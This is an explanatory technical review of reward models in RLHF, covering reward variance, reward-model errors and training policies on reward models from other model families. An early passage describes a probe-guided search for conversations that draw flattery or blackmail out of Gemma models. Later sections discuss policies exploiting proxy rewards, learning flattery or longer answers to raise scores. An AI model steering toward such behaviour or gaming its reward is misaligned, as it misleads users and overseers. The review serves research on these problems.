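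With 128 solutions per problem on MATH500, selection by the new 4-billion-parameter verifier gave 79.0%, compared with 70.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Another process reward model, EurusPRM-Stage2, fell from 36.0% with 32 solutions to 31.0% with 128. The new training method explains only part of the difference. Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode scored 72.4% as a verifier without this training, and a version of the new verifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 60.6%. These results compare verifiers with each other, so they don't show how much worse any of them performs when the policy changes.

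The most encouraging transfer result comes from outside mathematics. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) searched for conversations that lead a language model into unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or blackmail. They guided the search with a value probe, a linear function of the model's internal activations that predicts how strongly the behaviour will appear in the current and later turns, as scored by another language model.

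To test transfer, Jao and Lampinen took conversations with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ran the text through larger models to get new activations, and fitted a probe for each larger model. They kept the original scores, so the labels still reflected what the small model had done next. On Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, these probes worked as well as probes fitted to the larger models' own conversations. The average peak score for the unwanted behaviour was about 0.8 with either kind of probe, compared with 0.72 when the search chose at random. On Gemma 4 31B, from the next generation, the transferred probes reached 0.79 and random choice reached 0.68.

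The labels may have transferred well because they include scores for text already in the conversation, which don't depend on which model continues it. The models are also closely related, and Jao and Lampinen did not test transfer between model families. The margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 0.03 on the two Gemma 3 models, which would be more than a third of the probes' advantage over random choice.

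## Why one reward model teaches some policies and not others

Selection depends only on which output scores highest, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a policy's likely outputs all get nearly the same score, training is slow even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. The same reward model may give another policy's likely outputs widely different scores and train that policy quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea in theorems and tested it on small language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

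### Reward variance

For a prompt x and a policy π, the reward variance is

Var(x) = the average, over outputs y sampled from π, of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

where r̄(x) is the average score of π's outputs for that prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent outputs. Accuracy, by contrast, ignores the size of these gaps.

The arbitrary constant c(x) doesn't affect the variance of the scores, but doubling all the scores quadruples it. Variances are therefore comparable only between reward models whose scores are on a common scale.

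Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model scores half of policy A's answers 0 and the other half 1, which gives a variance of 0.25. It scores half of policy B's answers 0.50 and the other half 0.52, which gives a variance of 0.0001. If the higher score always marks the better answer, the reward model's accuracy is 100% for both policies.

### Why training stalls

Most RLHF uses policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs from the policy and raise the probability of those that score above average. A language model computes its probabilities from internal numbers called logits. In the simplest mathematical case, a tabular policy, every complete output has a logit of its own. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit of output y at a rate proportional to

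π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

For A's better answer this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and for B's it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If each policy has only these two outputs, both go through the same stages, but B takes 50 times as long. If A needs 1,000 steps to raise the share of better answers from 50% to 90%, B needs 50,000.

A KL penalty makes this worse. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.05, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments, A's best policy gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time, while B's gives it only 60%, however long training lasts.

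In a real language model, outputs and prompts share the same weights. For such models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

where the average runs over the training prompts. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. The variance term is 1.6 for A and 21.5 for B, so it is about 14 times larger for B. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2, which gives the factor of 50 in the example.

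Razin and a different group of co-authors had already shown that low reward variance makes the gradient, the signal that drives each update, very small. Their result left open whether the gradient could recover after a few steps. The newer proof rules out a quick recovery by showing that the quantities that determine how fast the gradient can change are also very small.

The bound limits how fast training can progress when variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress when variance is high, so the factor of 14 doesn't predict training time. The bound's constant also depends on output length and on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. That response can grow during training, which could in theory make up for low variance.

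### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

Two further theorems compare reward models directly, but only for tabular policies. Like the bound above, they assume very small training steps and exact gradients, computed over every possible output. Real training has to estimate the gradient from a few samples.

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model's accuracy alone does not determine how quickly it improves a policy. For any starting policy, they construct a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly but takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, because its scores all lie in a narrow band. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but still works quickly. It gives one excellent output a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but training only needs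 to find the excellent output. The time this takes is at most inversely proportional to how often the starting policy writes that output.

At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually train policies badly. For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, since it picks the best of the n samples. A developer could therefore get excellent results from using a reward model to select a policy's outputs, but almost no improvement from training the same policy on it.

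The other theorem shows that how quickly a policy learns from a given reward model depends on the policy. For example, a problem may have an algebraic proof and a geometric proof, both excellent. One reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic proof, and another only to the geometric one. A policy that writes the algebraic proof 10% of the time and the geometric one almost never will learn quickly from the algebraic reward model. Under the geometric reward model, nearly all of its outputs get the same low score, so learning can take arbitrarily long. For a policy with the opposite probabilities, the results are reversed. The theorem compares policies with the same initial average gold reward, so the difference isn't due to one policy starting out better.

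These constructions are extreme, and no developer would train a reward model that recognises a single output. They prove that accuracy can't guarantee fast training, but they don't prove that ordinary reward models differ enough for this to matter.

### One policy, six reward models

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The gold reward came from ArmoRM, a strong open reward model.

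Five of the reward models learned from the same prompts but different answers. For each prompt, the training pair came either from the Pythia policy itself or from UltraFeedback, whose answers other models had written. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model uses ArmoRM's scores but multiplies them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. On those prompts, this preserves the order of the scores but removes most of their spread.

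| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

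Replacing all the on-policy pairs with off-policy ones raised off-policy accuracy from 0.630 to 0.762, but cut on-policy accuracy from 0.660 to 0.587 and halved the variance. Of the five reward models, the one with no on-policy pairs would have ranked first on a benchmark made of other models' answers.

The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale by dividing each one's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. Each model's total variance is therefore about 1, so the variances in the table are roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which provide no signal for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

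They then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output's score with those of other outputs for the same prompt. The reward model with perfect ranking and low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs (an epoch here covers half of the prompts), training on a learned reward model even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage didn't last, because longer training on a proxy can lead to overoptimization.

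Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

The next table shows how well each property of the six reward models predicted the gains after one epoch. The last row averages the variance with accuracy measured on both kinds of output.

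| Property | Proxy reward gain (Pearson) | Gold reward gain (Pearson) | Gold reward gain (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. One of the six reward models was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, and it contributes heavily to the negative correlations with accuracy. Razin and colleagues warn that those correlations wouldn't hold for every set of reward models.

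Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from them which of the two helped the policy. The evidence that variance matters independently of accuracy comes from the artificial reward model and the slow start under the gold reward.

The correlation of 0.98 with the proxy gain is also partly due to units. A policy that improves by one standard deviation of the scores within a prompt gains 0.79 on the common scale under the reward model with the highest variance, but only 0.33 under the one with the lowest. The gold gain doesn't have this problem, because its scale is the same for every reward model.

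Repeats with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results. In three of them, which varied the policy's earlier training and the gold reward, the Pearson correlation between variance and gold gain was 0.26 to 0.41. With only six reward models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with gold gain in all three, at 0.29, 0.73 and 0.89. The 0.29 came from a repeat in which the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance could do little to predict differences in their gold gains.

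*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also supports the weaker claim, that the most accurate reward model need not be the best one to train on. It reports this for reward models that are language models and generate their verdicts as text.

### Four public reward models, six policies

Razin and colleagues also tested reward models released by other teams, which is closer to how a developer would reuse one. They chose four with very different scores on RewardBench and used each to train six policies. Four of the policies had been trained to imitate answers from UltraFeedback, and the two marked "Instruct" were Meta's finished chat models. The table gives the increase in gold reward, averaged over three runs, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading.

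| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

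The best reward model changed with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but had the lowest result for its Instruct version. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for four policies but was well behind two others for Pythia-1B. The standard deviation between runs was between 0.003 and 0.017, so some of the smaller gaps mean little, and the four results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are effectively tied. Lineage can't explain the changes between the two Pythia policies, since none of the four reward models descends from Pythia.

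Reward variance explains only part of the pattern. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies and produced the largest proxy gain every time. It also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, between 0.64 and 0.68, and was never the best at raising the gold reward. Reward variance includes errors as well as real differences in quality, so a noisy reward model can have high variance.

The four reward models also ranked in nearly the same order by variance for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B always had the highest variance and GRM-Gemma-2-2B the lowest. RM-Tulu-V2-8B ranked second except on the Instruct policies, where GRM-Llama-3.2-3B overtook it. This swap matches the change in the best reward model between the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. But for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B did worse than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B despite having slightly higher variance. For Pythia-1B, the reward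 model with the lowest variance did at least as well as any other.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy, but much weaker evidence that differences in variance explain why. The policies are also small by current standards, with at most about 3 billion parameters.

### Does dividing by the spread solve the problem?

If small gaps between scores slow training down, an obvious remedy is to enlarge them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another policy-gradient method, does this automatically. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and converts each score into

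(score − group average) / group standard deviation

Policy A's scores of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, and so do policy B's scores of 0.50 and 0.52. This removes B's disadvantage in the simplified example.

The division works in that example because the reward model makes no errors. Suppose instead that each of B's scores contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward model will then rank B's better answer below its worse one 39% of the time. A wrong ranking would usually push the policy only slightly in the wrong direction, but the division makes that push as strong as any other. The same errors hardly affect policy A, because its two kinds of answer differ by a full point.

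In image generation, for example, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes two popular reward models that give almost identical scores to different images for the same prompt. Dividing the score differences by such a small spread makes the policy train mostly on trivial differences, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the images get worse.

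In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying every score by the same number left their results unchanged. They point out that when variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, and larger scores amplify that noise along with the signal. In one repeat with Pythia-1B, they divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance, which made the variance term in their bound equal for all the reward models. The variance before this rescaling still had a correlation of 0.94 with the proxy gain and 0.28 with the gold gain, so the bound's variance term alone can't account for the differences between these reward models.

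Razin and colleagues also repeated the test of public reward models with GRPO on three of the policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was now clearly the best for Pythia-1B, with a gold gain of 0.131 against 0.101 for the next best. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the same on-policy accuracy, gave a gain of only 0.067. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead, and all four reward models gave gains between 0.274 and 0.290. The choice of reward model still mattered, and the best one depended on the training method as well as the policy.

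These runs seem to have used only two outputs per prompt, as the RLOO runs did. With two outputs, dividing by the spread gives the higher-scoring one a fixed positive value and the other the matching negative value, however close the scores were. Only the order of the scores can then affect training, so differences in variance probably don't explain the gap on Pythia-1B.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes increasing the variance of sampled outputs' scores before GRPO uses them. It argues from Razin and colleagues' bound that this makes training faster. But the bound gives only a minimum training time, and lowering it doesn't guarantee faster training. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, uniform stretching of the scores cancels out, and only changes in their relative spacing affect the policy.

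It is more reliable to sample more outputs per prompt, which reduces noise in the gradient, or to train the reward model to separate good and bad answers by a larger margin. Razin and colleagues suggest both but leave open how best to raise reward variance.

### Errors on outputs that the policy rarely writes

The effect of a wrong score also depends on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by how they affect the gold reward during training. The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and policies slightly more general than tabular ones, in which raising one output's probability can also raise or lower the probability of similar outputs.

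A reward model's errors can be benign when they affect only outputs that the policy rarely writes. The rate formula above multiplies each score's effect by π(y), so an output with a probability of one in a million has almost no influence at first. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, the policies trained on them stay close for a given length of training.

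"Sufficiently improbable" is a strict condition, because outputs have to be rarer the longer training runs. If their feature vectors have length 1, the limit on their probability falls by a factor of at least 22,000 for each unit of training time. Policy A takes about 6.6 of these units to go from 50% better answers to 90%. The guarantee is therefore too strict to use as a practical test, but the reason behind it is sound. That reason also fits the insulin experiment of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which a repaired reward worked for the usual length of training and failed only later.

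An error can also be benign if the wrong score is below the policy's current average. An output with such a score generally doesn't gain probability, so it makes little difference whether the score is slightly or far too low. But the error does matter if the output was the best one available, and a low-scoring output can still gain probability if it closely resembles high-scoring ones.

So a list of a borrowed reward model's errors isn't enough to predict the harm. If the model overrates answers that open with flattery, a policy that never flatters may train on it safely for a while, but one that flatters in a third of its answers would start learning to do it more often straight away.

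### Errors that speed up learning

Shang and colleagues' most surprising result is that a wrong score can make training faster than the gold reward would. This happens when the policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones. The example below shows the outputs of such a policy and assumes that the proxy reward is wrong only about the mediocre answer. "Push" is the rate at which each output's logit changes at the start of training.

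| Answer | Share of outputs | Gold reward | Push under gold reward | Proxy reward | Push under proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1.0 | +0.009 | 1.0 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.8 | +0.420 | −1.0 | −0.012 |
| Bad | 39% | −1.0 | −0.429 | −1.0 | −0.008 |

Under the gold reward, training reinforces the mediocre answer 47 times as strongly as the excellent one because the policy writes it more often. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. Nearly all its outputs then score 0.8, so the reward variance drops sharply and training becomes very slow before the policy can find the excellent answer. Under the proxy reward, only the excellent answer becomes more likely.

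Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. If its starting probability is p, training on the gold reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training on the proxy reward takes at most order p^(−1). The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks, and is only about 3 at p = one in a million, ignoring constants. The actual delay may be longer than the theorem guarantees.

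This case also shows a limit of measuring reward variance before training. The starting variance is 0.77 under the gold reward and 0.04 under the proxy reward, so a developer who chose by variance would pick the gold reward, which is slower. The bound of Razin and colleagues still holds, because it only rules out very fast progress when variance is low. It can't be used to predict a later collapse.

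The mechanism can also cause harm if a reward model gives a mediocre score to a common but bad answer. The policy can get stuck on that answer, even though the best answer still has the highest score. A check for bad outputs that score above good ones would miss this error, since the order is correct.

Whether a mediocre answer delays the policy in reaching an excellent one also depends on how similar the two answers are. If raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the excellent answer. If the two are very similar, the mediocre answer can be a useful step towards the excellent one, and giving it a low score may stop the policy from getting there. Lowering the scores of all mediocre answers could therefore make training worse.

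Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, scoring answers with rules instead of a reward model. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

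In some exceptions, where the constraints were very unequal, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. A policy that almost never meets both constraints scores zero on nearly every answer, so the all-or-nothing reward varies too little for the policy to learn from it. Shang and colleagues also used their categories to build a version of benchmark accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm, but even this only weakly predicted how well a reward model would train a given policy.

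## Training a policy on a reward model from another model family

A developer who wants to run RLHF without collecting preferences can download a public reward model and train a policy on its scores. The policy and reward model then often come from different model families, meaning different companies pretrained them on different data.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon took GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with 106 billion parameters, through eight stages of further training. In the last stage, the reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model built on Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B. This stage raised the policy's win rate against a baseline on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Two of three search benchmarks hardly changed, while the third, Seal-0, fell from 54.0 to 51.4.

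Chang and colleagues ran this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit the preference reward, which is easier to exploit than a check of the final answer. Their results show that a reward model can improve a much larger policy from another family, but not whether a reward model built on GLM would have done better.

### Scores during training or labels before it

In online training, as at Amazon, the reward model keeps scoring new outputs as the policy trains. The policy writes tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, and different model families usually divide text into different tokens. A program therefore has to convert the policy's tokens to text and then to the reward model's tokens. This takes extra engineering, but the two models can still be used together because the reward model returns a single number for the whole answer.

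Offline methods use the reward model only before training. It scores several answers to each prompt, and the developer makes a preference pair from a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one. The policy then learns from the finished pairs, most often by direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from a formula for the best policy π* under the usual KL-penalised objective:

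r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Like any term that depends only on the prompt, β log Z(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer y⁺ relative to that of the rejected answer y⁻, with both measured against π₀. The reward model no longer scores anything at this stage, so the policy can't exploit new errors in it, but the policy still learns whatever biases shaped the labels.

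The labels also discard the size of the gap between two scores. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, add that DPO pushes down one answer in a pair even when both are better than what the policy currently writes. They propose an offline method that replaces each score with a quantile, the share of π₀'s own answers to that prompt that score no higher. In their experiments on Llama and Mistral policies, it produced less length bias than DPO. Quantiles suit a borrowed reward model because they run from 0 to 1 whatever the model's original scale, but they can't correct answers that the model ranks in the wrong order.

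### A few base models underlie most public reward models

Developers often have to use a reward model from another family because most public reward models start from the same few base models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model as their base.

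The top models on RewardBench 2 are similarly concentrated. Malik and colleagues list 21 of them, of which four are general-purpose Gemini and Claude models. Of the other 17, nine have Llama in their names, four have Gemma and three have Qwen. The series that supplied Amazon's reward model, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), used only Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 as base models. Some reward models are even more closely related. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the developers of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B started from a finished Skywork reward model, so the two may well share errors.

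A developer with a Qwen policy can therefore use a reward model from the same family, as *GOPO* (2026) does by training Qwen3 policies on a Qwen3-based Skywork reward model. Developers with a GLM or OLMo policy have far fewer same-family reward models to choose from. Shang and colleagues used each of 13 public reward models to train two Llama policies, one OLMo policy and one Qwen policy, so every reward model was used to train at least two policies from outside its own family.

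People usually choose a reward model's base model for accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same data. The best alternatives to a Llama 3 model of similar size, often from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, scored 3 to 14% higher on RewardBench. The researchers didn't train policies on these reward models, and an experiment by Malik and colleagues suggests that a base model that produces a more accurate reward model can be a worse choice for training a policy.

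### The RewardBench 2 training experiment

Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of 17 reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The prompts came from Tulu's preference data, and β was 0.05. They tested the resulting policies on nine evaluations from Tulu's suite and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model.

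The policy started with an average score of 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained directly on the Tulu comparisons, scores 60.3. The table groups the 17 reward models by base model and training comparisons.

| Reward model's base | Training comparisons | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
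| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

All nine reward models in the top row worked about equally well, although their benchmark scores spanned 19 points. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 but gave much smaller gains. The best of them did no better than a reward model that the researchers had deliberately corrupted with reversed labels.

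The most accurate of the 17 reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and was trained on both sets of comparisons. It scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 and was also the best at picking among 16 of the Tulu policy's outputs, with an average of 56.4. But after PPO with this reward model, the policy scored 54.5, barely above its starting point. Another reward model started from Tulu and was trained for three epochs at a high learning rate, which probably made it overfit. It scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 and 48.0 in selection, yet the policy trained on it reached 60.2.

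A developer who chose between these two reward models by benchmark score, or even by how well each selected among the policy's own outputs, would have picked the one that barely improved the policy in training.

Reporting the best checkpoint makes every result look somewhat better and hides any later decline. A policy that learned nothing could score slightly above 54.1 at one checkpoint by luck, so the 0.4-point gain from the most accurate reward model is weak evidence of any improvement.

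### Base model or training data?

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to two mismatches, one in the base model and one in the prompts used to train the reward model. Some of the 17 reward models differ in only one of these respects, which allows a rough estimate of each effect. The table compares reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. Where it gives two results, the researchers trained two reward models with the same listed settings.

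| Training comparisons | Policy after PPO, Tulu-based reward model | Policy after PPO, Llama-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Tulu only | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Skywork only | 58.5 | not tested |

Changing the base from Tulu to Llama lowered scores by 4.6 to 5.9 points with the combined data and by 3.1 to 3.9 points with Tulu's data alone. Reward models with the same settings differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these drops.

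The reward model didn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the final version of Tulu 3 8B, which had further training after the SFT stage. The policies trained on them scored 59.8 and 59.9.

The effect of the training data is smaller and less certain. Using only Skywork's comparisons instead of only Tulu's lowered the score by 1.0 to 1.8 points, not much more than the difference between repeated runs. A second Skywork-only reward model, trained for two epochs, did worse, at 57.0.

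The prompts may not be the reason either. As with selection, Tulu's comparisons could have helped because there are more of them or because some include the policy's own answers. Adding Skywork's comparisons to Tulu's did no visible harm, so the problem seems to be that Tulu's data was missing.

### What could explain the gap

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy. That is a broad rule to base on one policy and three reward models built on one other model. The experiment also did not cross model families, since Tulu 3 8B is built on Llama. The researchers considered only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because other pairings are complicated to implement.

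The cause is still unknown. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at selecting among the policy's initial outputs, so they could evidently rank those outputs. Training must have gone wrong for some other reason, such as low reward variance or errors on outputs the policy produced only later in training.

Different scoring scales could also produce such a gap, unless the researchers first put all the scores on a common scale. If one reward model's scores are twice as spread out as another's, the same β restrains the policy only half as much. The researchers repeated the runs for the poorly performing reward models with β = 0.0325, and the gap remained. But this changed β by a factor of only 1.5, and the scales of two reward models can differ by much more.

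PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the reward the policy will get. Developers often initialize this network from the reward model's weights, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. If this experiment did the same, changing the reward model also changed the value network's initial weights, and poor initial weights could slow training even if the reward was good.

Reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which might matter too. During training, a Llama-based reward model could pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's phrasing, which might raise the score without improving the answers. A Tulu-based reward model would instead favour text like the policy's own, which would work somewhat like an extra KL penalty. Nobody has tested this explanation.

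If the scale of the scores is the cause, a developer could fix the problem by normalising them. If the value network is the cause, the developer could start it from the policy. But if the reward model pulls the policy towards another model's style, the developer would need a different reward model.

### Five public reward models on four policies

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, come closest to a test across model families. They used PPO to train four finished chat models on each of five public reward models and measured the results on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the change in each policy's average score.

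| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | +1.33 | +0.70 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | +1.60 | +0.34 | +1.20 | +0.76 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | +1.43 | +1.86 | +2.09 | +1.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | +1.85 | +2.08 | +2.89 | +2.15 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | +4.00 | +2.28 | +3.88 | +2.66 |

The reward models ranked in nearly the same order for all four policies, with WorldPM first and Skywork-27B second each time. Skywork-27B is built on Gemma 2, so it comes from a different model family than any of the policies trained with it.

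Skywork-8B's developers built it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Dou and colleagues used as the Llama policy. With Skywork-8B, that policy gained 1.86 points, which was between the gains on the two Qwen policies, and Skywork-27B did slightly better on the same Llama policy. This suggests that shared lineage mattered less here than in the Tulu experiment.

The InternLM2 reward models show some sign of working better with a policy from their own family. The 7B version added 1.33 points to the InternLM3 policy but an average of only 0.17 to the other three policies. The 20B version added 1.60 points to InternLM3 and an average of 0.77 to the others.

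The coding results show why this evidence is weak. InternLM2-Reward-7B raised the InternLM3 policy's coding score from 74.4 to 78.6 but lowered the Llama policy's from 70.7 to 59.2. This difference may not be due to crossing families, because InternLM3's coding ability was apparently harder to damage. None of the five reward models, whatever their base, lowered InternLM3's coding score by more than 0.3 points, while the Llama-based Skywork-8B lowered the score of its own base model by 3.2.

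An average can also hide large losses. The same InternLM2 reward model raised the Llama policy's score on general tasks from 15.6 to 25.4, which outweighed the drop in coding and left a small overall gain. A developer who tested only chat would have missed the drop. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, labels from this reward model also improved a Llama policy, so gains across these two families are not limited to PPO.

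Reward model size probably explains part of the ranking in the table. WorldPM has 72 billion parameters, and Skywork-27B was trained on the same data as Skywork-8B. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes on one 7-billion-parameter policy and found that the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best chat results. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. A large reward model from another family may therefore be a better choice than a small one from the policy's own family.

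The results of Dou and colleagues don't refute the Tulu finding. The four policies were finished chat models, which may have had less to gain than Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the public reward models differed in size and training data as well as family. Measuring the effect of family alone would require matched reward models for each policy, trained on the same data from different bases. The experiment does show that PPO with a reward model from another family can improve a policy, and that the reward model most closely related to a policy isn't always the best one for training it.

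Dou and colleagues obtained larger gains with their own reward model, POLAR-7B, which is built on InternLM2.5. They first trained it to recognise whether two outputs came from the same policy, using text from many varied language models, and then to match human rankings. During PPO, it compares each new answer with a reference answer. It raised the Llama policy's average by 9.0 points and the other three policies' averages by 6.0 to 6.7, so the largest gain was on a policy from another family.

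The reference answers gave POLAR information that the public reward models didn't use in training, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the reference answers can't explain the whole gain. When Dou and colleagues trained the InternLM3 policy to imitate them, its average score stayed at about 56.4, while training with POLAR-7B raised it to 63.2. The varied pool of models may have helped POLAR work across families, but the researchers didn't compare it with a pool from a single family.

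### Reusing the recipe

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use the training data and settings of the top reward model on RewardBench 2 to train a new reward model that fits their own setup, rather than use the top model as it is. For RLHF, that would mean starting from a model in the policy's lineage.

In the paper's own results, two Llama-based reward models trained on the combined Tulu and Skywork data for one epoch, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, scored 72.9 and 71.9 on the benchmark. The same recipe applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT gave a reward model that scored only 67.9, but the policy trained on it reached 60.4, compared with 54.5 and 55.8 for the policies trained on the Llama-based reward models.

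The starting checkpoint also affects the reward model's accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues found that starting from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B gave a RewardBench score of 84.2, compared with 72.9 for the pretrained Llama model it was built from. Later stages of preference training lowered the score by 3 to 5%. An SFT checkpoint is therefore a sensible default, and it is often the policy's starting point too.

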